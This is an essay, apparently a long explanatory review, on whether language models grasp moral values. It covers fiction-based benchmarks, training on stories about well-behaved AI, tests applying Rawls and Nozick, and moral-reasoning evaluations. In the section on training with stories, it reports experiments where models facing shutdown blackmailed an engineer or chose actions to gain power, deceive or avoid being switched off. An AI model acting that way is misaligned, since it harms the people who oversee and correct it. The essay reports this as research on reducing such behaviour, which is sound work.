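| Random answers | 52.4% |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the single rule "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% |
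| Gemini with a version of the Three Laws that a model had revised | 95.8% |

The lowest and highest figures measure different things. The 21.2% figure is based only on what each machine did in the story, and writers tend to choose moments when something goes wrong, such as HAL refusing to open the door in *2001*. The 95.8% figure is how often Gemini agreed with the raters on whether an answer was good or bad. It does not mean that Gemini would have acted well in 95.8% of the situations.

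Part of the rise from 79.4% to 95.8% may also come from a change in the question. Without rules, Gemini had to classify answers by whether they were desirable, but with rules it had to classify them by whether they broke the rules, which the researchers consider more straightforward. Gemini reached 91.0% with one very general rule, so it probably had most of the information about what the raters wanted before it was given any detailed rules.

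A model wrote the questions from memory, so some of them get the stories wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself. In the model's version, Skynet is about to launch its missiles to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors do not matter here, because an invented dilemma can test a model as well as a remembered one. That seems fair for a test of decisions, but the error changed Skynet's motive from self-defence to misguided benevolence, and much of what can be learned from a story concerns its characters' motives. The model had also already been trained on these famous stories, and presumably on what audiences thought of them.

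The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a language model can say what most people would want a machine to do in a fairly clear case. It is weaker evidence about good societies, because people disagree much more about what makes a society good than about nuclear war. The researchers also draw the bolder conclusion that an AI system with broad abilities naturally acquires common sense, so it is unlikely to turn humanity into paper clips when told to make them. But a system that can recognise a bad act may still commit it.

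### What a film adds to its script

*WALL-E* has almost no dialogue in its first half hour. Viewers infer that the robot is lonely from the way he watches an old musical and clasps his own hands. In the benchmark's version, the robot states that he has worked alone for centuries, so the model doesn't have to infer his loneliness. In *2001*, Stanley Kubrick shows the deaths of three sleeping astronauts mainly through lines going flat on a monitor, while HAL's voice stays calm. A plot summary would include the killings but could leave out the calm, which causes much of the audience's horror.

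Faces, tone and timing can also reveal what a speaker leaves out. Suppose a minister in C announces that elections will take place "when the time is right". If he pauses and glances at a general before the last four words, viewers will suspect that there won't be any. A transcript would include the glance only if the person writing it had already noticed that the glance mattered.

Researchers have begun to test whether models can use such evidence. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva et al., 2025) tested whether models that accept video can tell what characters in short films think, want and feel. The models generally did better with the images than without them, but still made poor use of them. Hearing the dialogue did not consistently help more than reading it. Video models have improved since, so these results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The questions were also about the characters'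 states of mind, so a model could answer them all correctly without judging whether anyone had behaved well.

Films also present events from a point of view. D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) shows the Ku Klux Klan as heroes riding to the rescue. It uses fast cutting and frightened faces to make the audience hope they arrive in time. A machine that learned values from such cues would learn what Griffith wanted his audience to feel. To recognize that the film is racist, the machine would need to know facts about the Klan that Griffith left out.

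### Villains and unreliable narrators

Novelists work as hard on their villains as on their heroes. Humbert Humbert, the narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, abuses a young girl and describes the abuse in charming prose. A base model trained on the novel gets better at continuing Humbert's sentences.

Attentive readers find evidence against Humbert in his own account, such as his passing remark that the girl sobs at night when she thinks he is asleep. A model can learn to use that evidence, and it can also learn from the many critics who have called Humbert a monster. Reviews, essays and online arguments contain many explicit moral judgments like this, which the fiction itself may lack.

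Sometimes a narrator gives a label that most readers reject. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is a sin, as he has heard all his life. He decides to help his friend Jim anyway and concludes that he will go to hell. Twain never steps in to say that Huck is wrong. A program that relied on the narrator's words, as the Goofus and Gallant programs relied on the comic's labels, would learn that Huck behaved wickedly. To do better, it would have to notice that Jim is kind and frightened, and understand why that matters more than what Huck has heard.

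So villains and unreliable narrators need not prevent a machine from understanding values. They may even help, since people who know how cruel characters justify themselves can recognise the same excuses elsewhere. But the ability to continue both Humbert's story and his victim's doesn't determine whose side a model takes, and its developers may want to influence that.

### Training on stories about well-behaved machines

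In many stories about AI, a machine turns against its makers. A base model that receives the instruction "You are an AI assistant" might therefore continue the text as one of those machines would. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several small language models from scratch. One model's training text included extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems resist a temptation and have reasons for doing so. These included science-fiction passages and film plot summaries, as well as news reports, research papers and textbook chapters.

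The researchers then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI system gain power, deceive people or avoid being switched off. The ordinary model chose this action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On a second set of questions, which the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rates less, to 31% and 22%. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the first rate to 51% and did not change the second.

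Much of the benefit survived post-training. When the models were also instructed to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on accounts of good behaviour. Oddly, the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, though they also found that adding accounts of bad behaviour in some ways did lasting harm. Because the documents mixed fiction with other kinds of text, the results do not show how much the stories contributed.

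In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested stories more directly. In earlier experiments, Claude and other models had played an AI agent that was about to be shut down and had found out about an engineer's affair, and some of them blackmailed the engineer. The researchers suspected that Claude took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and continued as a fictional AI would. They used models to write about 12,000 stories in which AI characters behave well by the standards of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was designed around blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other training documents about good conduct reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3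 to 3. Training on a large mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI system in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Storytellers can include such reasoning by narrating what a character thinks. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of their stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

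These experiments are relevant to the paper-clip argument because models that chose blackmail often wrote about the ethics first. One correctly wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead anyway to pursue its goal.

The trained models did not fully adopt the values they had read about either. They gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Apparently, a model can learn the values of a character called Claude at least partly in the way the historian of absolute monarchy learned the courtier's. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic changed several parts of its training over that period, and it says that aligning highly intelligent AI is an unsolved problem.

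Other people have tried the same idea with novels. Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes 5,000 AI-generated novels that add a helpful AI companion to well-known plots, including that of *Huckleberry Finn*. *Huckleberry Finn* shows how hard it can be to define good conduct, since a companion who respected the law and customs of Huck's world would have sent Jim back to his owner. *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* reports "mildly positive" first results from a follow-up experiment with stories about benevolent beings.

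### Can fiction teach us what is good?

Stories can change how a model behaves, but they might do so whether or not the conduct they present as admirable is good. Philosophers disagree about whether even people learn anything about value from fiction.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks people can learn values from stories. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argued that a writer can express some truths about how to live only through a detailed story, because those truths depend on noticing what matters in a particular situation. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she applied this to public life and discussed Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*. In the novel, a schoolteacher asks a girl named Sissy Jupe whether a nation with fifty million pounds is prosperous. She says she cannot know unless she knows who has got the money. He then describes a town of a million people where only twenty-five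 starve to death in the streets each year, and she says it must be just as hard on those who starve, however many others there are. Nussbaum thinks novels train readers to see people as Sissy does, as individuals with their own lives, and that judges and officials need this ability.

Jerome Stolnitz took the opposite view in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992). He argued that when we try to state what we have learned from a novel, we get something banal. The lesson of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, is that pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart, which people already know without reading the novel. He also argued that there is no method for confirming what a novel seems to teach. Scientists can check each other's results, but if one novelist suggests that suffering improves people and another that it ruins them, we have no way to find out from literature who is right.

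In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), the philosopher Gregory Currie accepts that we may learn from fiction but thinks we claim to learn far more than the evidence supports. A novelist's skill at making characters convincing does not show that real people think and act like them. Some experimental evidence has also weakened. In 2013, psychologists reported that reading a short piece of literary fiction made people better at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes, but larger studies later failed to reproduce the effect.

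Nussbaum can accept that Sissy's point sounds obvious once stated. The teacher in *Hard Times* could have stated it too, but he didn't think of it when he looked at his figures. On this view, a reader gains the habit of asking about the twenty-five. The Anthropic experiments give this some support in machines, because the stories affected how a model behaved in situations they did not describe. But the experiments don't answer Currie's objection, because nothing in the training checked whether the stories were right. The researchers had decided beforehand what good conduct was and wrote stories to match, or had models write them.

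### The happy city of Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" is about a society that seems perfect. The people of Omelas are happy, intelligent and peaceful, and they have no king or slaves. Le Guin's narrator doubts that readers will believe in such a place and invites them to add whatever they think it needs, including trains and washing machines. Then the narrator describes a locked basement room where a child sits alone in the dark, hungry, filthy and afraid. The city's prosperity and joy depend on this child's misery and would end the same day if anyone cleaned, fed or comforted the child.

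Everyone in the city knows about the child. Most people learn of it when they are between eight and twelve, and many go to see it. They feel disgust and rage, then gradually persuade themselves that the child has suffered too much to enjoy freedom. A few instead leave the city by themselves and never come back, and the narrator cannot say where they go.

A machine needs only a descriptive grasp of values to summarise this story. It has to report that most citizens accept the bargain, some do not, and many readers find it horrifying. People have discussed the story for decades, so a language model could compile a very good summary from critics' writing.

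To explain why the bargain troubles readers, the machine would need to understand their reasons. The child never agreed to it and gets nothing from it. The citizens keep the child in the room so that they can stay happy, so they are doing more than failing to prevent the suffering. Yet freeing the child would destroy the happiness of thousands of people who did not design the arrangement, so readers cannot simply tell the citizens to open the door. The story also reminds many readers of the people whose hard, badly paid work supports their own comfort.

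A researcher could check whether a model understood these reasons by changing the story in ways that no critic has discussed. An adult who volunteered and can leave at any time might take the child's place. The citizens might know nothing about the room, or they might draw lots every year to decide who goes in. Someone who understands the original can say which changes would make the bargain less troubling and which would only make it troubling in another way. The lottery would remove the objection that one person bears the whole burden for life, but not the objection that the city locks somebody up against their will. A model that condemned every version in the same words would probably have learned only how people write about Omelas.

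Le Guin does not say whether the bargain is wrong, so anyone judging it has to decide. Someone who counts only total happiness may have to accept it, while someone who thinks nobody may use a child this way will reject it whatever the benefits. Readers also disagree about the people who leave. Some admire them for refusing to share in the happiness, and others object that they save their own consciences but leave the child where it is.

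A model can easily write "Omelas is unjust", so we would learn more about its own judgement from what it does when nobody mentions the story. Suppose an official in B asks an AI agent to plan next year's budget, and the plan that suits almost everyone best leaves one children's home without heating. We would have reason to doubt that the agent held the view it expressed about Omelas if it proposed that plan without comment, while an objection would be some evidence, though not proof, that it held that view.

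## Applying Rawls and Nozick to an invented society

Le Guin leaves her readers to work out what is wrong with Omelas, but political philosophers usually state their reasons as general principles. A researcher can therefore describe a society that nobody has written about and check whether a model applies those principles to it correctly. Asghari and Biały tested seven language models this way in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, using the theories of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick.

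Asghari and Biały asked each model to imagine a world of flat, sentient shapes such as triangles, squares and pentagons. The fewer angles a shape has, the more easily it joins the Highest Council, and shapes have no influence on how many angles they get. In separate prompts, the model had to explain how to make this world just according to Rawls and according to Nozick. They searched Google for either philosopher's name with geometric shapes and found nothing relevant, so the models probably had no ready-made answer to copy.

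### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill, or what talents they would have. He called this situation the original position. A rich man might normally favour low taxes, but he would have no reason to favour the rich if he did not know whether he would be one of them. Rawls thought that people in this position would want the worst-off to do as well as possible, since they might be among them.

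Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would agree on two principles. The first, the principle of equal liberty, gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the right to vote and to hold public office. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He called this last condition the difference principle. He ranked equal liberty first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle.

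Society C violates equal liberty because its citizens cannot vote, and an income of 100 for everyone does not make up for that. Rawls allowed exceptions only for societies too poor to make the basic liberties effective, and C is rich. A and B both hold free elections, so if opportunities are fair in both, the difference principle determines which is more just. That is A, where the poorest group earns 40, compared with 30 in B. But Rawls did not want equality for its own sake. If A could keep its elections and move to incomes of 120, 70 and 45, he would favour the change, because the poorest group would gain 5.

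The citizens who voted for B without knowing which group they would join were in something like the original position, but they chose differently. The economist John Harsanyi thought such a choice could be rational, because someone with an equal chance of being anyone would pick the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls replied that people behind the veil do not know their chances, and that they would be unwise to gamble with their whole lives.

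In the world of shapes, angles resemble inborn talents or the class a person is born into, which Rawls attributed to luck. A Rawlsian would probably start with the rules for joining the council and ask why a hexagon should have a worse chance of a seat than an equally able triangle.

### Nozick and the history behind the incomes

Nozick began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that individuals have rights, which nobody may violate even to make society better overall. His entitlement theory has three parts. People can come to own things that nobody owned before if they acquire them justly. They can pass on what they own through gifts and voluntary exchange. If someone got something by theft or fraud, the injustice has to be put right. Nozick thought that when everyone has come by their property in these ways, the distribution is just, however unequal it is. He also thought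 the state should do no more than protect people's lives, liberty and property.

To defend this view, Nozick asked readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Everyone paid willingly, so he saw nothing unjust in the result. Society A would lose its equality in the same way once its citizens began paying to hear a popular singer. To restore it, the government would have to ban the concerts or take some of the singer's earnings. Critics reply that Nozick assumes people have a right to all the money they receive, when a fair system of property might include taxes from the start.

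Nozick could not rank A, B and C by their incomes, because he would need to know how people came to have them. B might be perfectly just if its richest group earned 90 through work and trade, but unjust if their grandparents had stolen the land. A's equality might result from constant confiscation. Nozick did not count the vote among the basic rights he started from, so the lack of elections would not by itself make C unjust. However, soldiers who used force against people standing peacefully in a queue would violate those people's rights.

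Nozick would also have judged the shapes differently from Rawls. He thought people can be entitled to what their talents bring them even if they did nothing to deserve those talents, so a triangle's luck would not have troubled him much. He would have asked where the council got its power and whether it used that power for anything beyond protecting everyone's rights.

### How the seven models did

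Before the main test, Asghari and Biały checked whether the models had been trained on the two philosophers' writing. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely next words a model has at each step, so a model that predicts every word with certainty has a perplexity of 1. They could measure this for only four of the seven models. Those four scored between 2.3 and 4.0 on the passage in which Rawls states his two principles, and between 3.2 and 13.9 on a famous passage by Nozick. By comparison, they scored about 1.4 on the best-known sentence of the American Declaration of Independence, and between 140 and 260 on a remark by a colleague of the researchers. The training data for these four models evidently included the principles, or very similar text, many times.

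A model could therefore recite Rawls from memory, so the researchers graded the answers on three levels: recalling the theory, applying it to the shapes, and reflecting on its own answer.

| Model | Recalled Rawls | Applied Rawls | Recalled Nozick | Applied Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2-27B (Google) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
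| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ-32B-preview (Alibaba) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reflected on its answers. On Rawls, it compared angles with natural talents and proposed compensating the shapes that had more of them. Then it wrote "But wait" and noted that the difference principle permits inequality when the worst-off benefit. It suggested that a council of triangles might therefore be acceptable if it passed laws that helped pentagons and hexagons. It also raised the possibility that triangles are more mobile and hexagons more stable, in which case the council would need both.

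This answer impressed Asghari and Biały, though they rated it slightly below QwQ's answer on Nozick. A Rawlsian could judge this answer more harshly. Seats on a ruling council are public offices, so equal liberty and fair opportunity apply to them before the difference principle does. Rawls would not let triangles keep their easier access just because they governed well, just as he would not accept C because its rulers made everyone rich. In correcting itself, QwQ stated the difference principle accurately but applied it where another part of the theory takes priority.

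QwQ considered whether Nozick would demand equal opportunities for all shapes, and then whether he would accept an unequal council as long as nobody's rights were violated. It wrote that it was "a bit stuck" because Nozick's theory is mainly about property and exchange, which is a sensible difficulty to raise. Its final answer was odder because it required the shapes to have acquired their angles justly, even though they receive them at creation.

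The weakest answers mixed up the two philosophers. Qwen2.5-7B's answer attributed Rawls's "justice as fairness" and difference principle to Nozick, and its proposals for the shapes mixed both theories. Llama-3.1-8B's answer contained a similar mistake. Both answers also misread the prompt by treating shapes with few angles as disadvantaged. Llama's answer therefore suggested giving these shapes priority for desirable positions, which they already had. Perhaps the models associated having fewer of something with being worse off. They may also have been influenced by Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), a satire about living shapes in which rank rises with the number of sides and narrow triangles serve as soldiers and labourers. If they were, the scenario was less unfamiliar than the Google search suggested.

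The grades deserve some caution. Asghari and Biały credited Llama-3.1-8B with applying Rawls even though it reversed which shapes were disadvantaged. They marked all the answers themselves, against their own understanding of the theories, and they acknowledge that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. They used only one scenario, and tested models that were among the leading ones in December 2024. Current models are much more capable.

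Asghari and Biały also concede that the philosophers' names and familiar phrases about inequality might have triggered stock passages, regardless of the shapes. They think this cannot explain QwQ's more inventive suggestions. It seems unlikely that QwQ was repeating a passage about hexagons on a council, but a model can go beyond repetition and still only partly understand the reasons.

### Hills on moral understanding

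In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the British philosopher Alison Hills gave a detailed account of what grasping a moral reason involves. She distinguished understanding why something is wrong from knowing that it is wrong, and even from knowing why. Suppose a trusted friend tells you that C is unjust because its citizens have no vote. You may then know that C is unjust and why, but still have no idea whether it would help to let citizens elect a council with no powers.

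According to Hills, someone who understands why C is unjust can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude that C is unjust when told only that the citizens have no vote, and she can give the reason when told only that C is unjust. She can do both in similar cases, such as a country that lets only landowners vote. These abilities need not be perfect, since understanding comes in degrees.

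The shapes experiment asked models to explain a theory in their own words and apply it to a new case. But it gave them only one new case, so we can't tell whether they would have changed their conclusions for the right reasons if the facts had changed. For example, if a shape could add or remove angles by exercising for a week, Rawls's complaint about luck would lose much of its force. And if triangles made better decisions, a Rawlsian might accept a council with many triangles on it, provided that hexagons had a fair chance to learn the same skills. A model with a good grasp of Rawls should be able to work through such changes.

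Hills also thought that someone who understands why an act is wrong believes that it is wrong. The models had to say what would be just "according to" Rawls or Nozick, not what they believed themselves. Because the two philosophers disagree, a model that did well on both could not have been reporting one settled view of its own. It was like the historian who can explain a courtier's opinions without sharing them.

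### The facsimile problem

A sceptic may doubt even that much, because a model may produce a convincing copy of moral reasoning without doing any. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). Models have learned from the standard examples in moral philosophy and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a standard example is weak evidence that the model is reasoning.

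Joshua May, one of the group, explained the distinction behind this in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and has moral competence if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. The difference matters if, for example, a hospital uses a model to allocate organs, because the model must handle patients unlike any in its training data. Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would be the best evidence that it will.

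Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes a proposal to test models on cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data and that invite a wrong answer. In one case, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who would be the son's genetic half-sibling. The case resembles incest, but no relatives have sex with each other, and the child's genetic parents need not be related. A model that warned about inbreeding would apparently be responding to the resemblance. A more perceptive one might discuss what the family should tell the child, or whether the son felt free to refuse.

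Haas and colleagues also want researchers to change one detail of a case at a time. Some changes ought to affect the verdict. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday ought to make no difference. In the world of shapes, a researcher could give the shapes colours instead of angles. A model that applied Rawls differently to blue shapes than to triangles would be responding to a detail that ought not to matter.

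Models have often failed this kind of test. According to UAB Reporter, researchers found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which small differences in wording affected models' decisions far more than people's.

The wording affected people too, though. In *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, a student asks whether we could prove moral competence in humans if we held them to the same standard. We probably could not. We give other people the benefit of the doubt partly because we know they learned about cruelty and fairness in roughly the way we did, and a language model did not. That difference justifies stricter tests for models, but hardly a standard that no amount of success could meet. If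 a model kept giving good reasons in thousands of new cases and ignored the irrelevant changes, the claim that it was merely copying would become hard to distinguish from the claim that it understood.

Haas and colleagues also point out that moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, a difficulty that no clever question can solve. They suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

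### What readers' ratings measure

People often prefer a machine's moral advice to a person's. The comparison with professional ethicists by Dillion and colleagues is one example. In another, a 2024 study by Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults rated explanations of moral judgements without knowing who had written them, and they scored GPT-4's above other people's on almost every measure. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* adds that models may be close to giving moral advice at a human level.

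These results show that many people find the advice helpful and sensible, which matters if they are going to follow it, but they don't show what the advice is based on. A reader of an advice column sees one finished answer and cannot tell whether its writer could handle a harder version of the problem. Post-training has also given the models a lot of practice at writing what readers like. *A moral Turing test*, a study of the older GPT-3.5 models, found that people's beliefs about who wrote a moral judgement can also influence whether they agree with it.

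A reader's rating is most informative when the reader could have spotted a mistake. Anyone can object if a model recommends torture, but few readers would notice QwQ's mistake of applying the difference principle to a public office. Some might even have rated the answer higher for it.

### Finding what matters in a story

Most tests, like Delphi's examples, make the task easier for the model because their writers have already picked out the facts that matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for concentrating on whether models match human judgements.

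Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people on both neat and untidy cases. The first of their two experiments used 12 short dilemmas from published research. Six models and a group of ordinary people explained which features of each dilemma mattered, how much, and why. They also gave a verdict and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of these five points.

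No model did significantly worse than people on any point, and four of the six did better at identifying what mattered. The advantage was modest. The researchers' figures imply that GPT-4o, the most consistently successful model, would beat the human answer on that point about 58% of the time. But the human answers were the best of several for each dilemma, so the models were compared with better than average human answers.

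The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection of lifelike stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details left in. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying which features mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been slightly ahead of people in the published cases, would win only about 41% of comparisons. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at judging how much each feature mattered. The models' main weakness was in identifying the relevant features, since none differed significantly from people in giving reasons for the features they had found or in reaching a clear conclusion.

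The experiment also included answers by professional philosophers, and readers rated them no higher than those of ordinary people. The philosophers' training may have given them no advantage with everyday cases, or readers may not have recognised the advantage. The second explanation would be another reason not to rely on ratings. The two experiments used different human answers and different readers, as well as different styles of case, so the drop is only suggestive. The comparison is worth repeating with current models.

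Real societies don't come with a summary of their injustices. A report on a district of C might spend forty pages on harvests, railways and school repairs and mention only in passing that the district court has not heard a case since spring. A model could apply Rawls correctly to a question about courts and still write a positive summary of that report.

### Marking the reasoning

To avoid relying on readers' impressions, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write marking criteria for the 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*. In one, an AI research agent could bend the rules on reporting to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies a particular consideration or weighs it against another. The criteria have weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A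 language model then decides which criteria an answer meets.

The researchers mainly marked the notes that models write before they answer. Fourteen models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about explaining how different considerations relate to one another. Being good at mathematics or programming did not predict a good score. Smaller models often beat larger ones, apparently because they wrote longer notes and so mentioned more of what the markers were looking for.

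In a separate test of 150 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues told the models which theory to use, as Asghari and Biały had. The theories did not include Rawls's or Nozick's. Models averaged about 65% with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and 66% with Kant's ethics, but 57% with David Gauthier's theory, in which morality is a bargain among self-interested people. This supports Asghari and Biały's suggestion that models apply a theory better when more people have written about it, although training could also favour some theories.

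The researchers' own checks suggest that the 48% score was measured against a very high standard. They asked experts to write strong answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, with two groups arguing for opposite conclusions. These answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar averages show that the criteria did not favour either conclusion, and the low scores show that a good philosopher with limited space would miss a large share of the points.

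Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates the models. They first asked the models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. The lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' lists. The same models had scored about 70% when they only discussed the dilemmas. So the models could often identify considerations that they left out of an ordinary answer.

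Models also listed considerations that the philosophers had missed. On 100 dilemmas, 11 models listed 5,748 points that the human lists lacked, while the human lists had 2,542 points that the models' lists lacked. Much of the difference came from general advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, harms and benefits, each side listed about 900 points that the other lacked.

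Zhu and Lazar mainly object to how the criteria were worded. Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but many of the criteria were too specific or combined several demands. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the ones that broke this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The rewrite changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

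The reply refutes the claim that models cannot identify the considerations a philosopher would raise, but it shows less about how well models reason with those considerations. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. In the list-writing task, another very small model covered 81% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. That may be true, but we cannot learn much about the best models from a test on which such different models score almost equally. Language models also did the rewriting and the marking, and GPT-5.4 was among the models tested, though its score rose by about as much as the others'.

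Listing considerations is also the easier part of judging a society. Most models could now say that C is prosperous and stable and that its citizens cannot vote. A person who understood Rawls would add that prosperity cannot make up for the lack of a vote, and explain why. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a checklist is not enough to test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasons given, and that models might still fail in messier situations where they have to find out for themselves what matters. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues, one of whom is Lazar.

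### Newer models

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar writes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, though this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. He invites readers to ask one of the best models about a personal dilemma or a question of public policy, and expects it to give a more sensible answer than most people would.

RIET Lab tested twelve frontier models on applying a moral principle to a situation, which is close to what Asghari and Biały asked of theirs. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the answer format and the framing of the task, not from an inability to reason. Lazar's research has mostly concerned whether models recognise and understand reasons, and he accepts that a model could do this well and still tend not to act on them.

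## Models trained on the texts of earlier centuries

Current language models will answer that slavery is wrong, but most of the people who wrote their training text would agree, so we can't tell from their answers whether a model could find its sources mistaken. A better test would be a model trained only on writing from a period that accepted slavery or denied women the vote. If it could work out that the practice was wrong, a model trained on our writing might identify wrongs that we accept.

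### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would repeat them to millions of users and so help entrench today's moral errors. They wanted AI systems to learn how moral views change.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, they trained a smaller and a larger model, 18 in all, to stand in for the people of that time. They used a questionnaire of 5,104 questions, many of them about moral dilemmas, to give each model a profile of 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gave to loyalty.

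An AI system then moved through the centuries in order, learning at each step which answers that century's model preferred. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks. In the "following" task, the system had to match the current century's profile. In the "prediction" task, it scored higher the closer it came to the profiles of later centuries. In the "co-evolution" task, they also trained the simulated people on the system's answers, so that each influenced the other, and measured how close the people came to later centuries' values.

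They compared two kinds of method. One trains the system on the current century's preferences. The other works out how preferences have changed so far, assumes the change will continue, and trains the system on the predicted preferences.

| Task | Best score, current preferences | Best score, extrapolated preferences | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.03 | 6.95 | 8 |
| Prediction | 31.68 | 31.33 | 45 |
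| Co-evolution | 38.65 | 38.96 | 45 |

Extrapolation made little difference to the best scores, even on the prediction task. Qiu and colleagues call these results "merely exploratory". Some combinations of methods damaged the models so badly that they could no longer answer the questionnaire.

High scores like these are easy to get if the nine centuries' models have similar values, and on some basic moral questions they did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable through history, but concede that their models reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that all 18 models were built from Llama 3, a Meta model already trained on modern text. Another modern model cleaned up the old documents and put them into modern English. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century model how God and the King were related, it answered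 that God was the ultimate ruler, but that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God. This reads more like a modern encyclopedia's description of medieval beliefs than something a medieval believer would have said.

The scoring also assumes that later values are better. Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress, yet they measure progress by closeness to later centuries. If the twenty-first century had brought slavery back, a system would have scored well for predicting or even encouraging its return.

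They also leave open how a new moral concept could arise. Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken a preference already on the questionnaire, but it cannot add a new question to it. For example, people only began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, and no trend in earlier answers about manners or loyalty would have produced the concept.

### Models with a cut-off date

A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the Second World War and the Holocaust. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that a model trained on modern text likewise cannot forget later events, even after further training on old documents. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that modern models prompted to write like people of the past did not do so convincingly, and that extra training on period texts still left differences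 that human readers could spot. They also examined a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and considered training only on period texts to be the only approach guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

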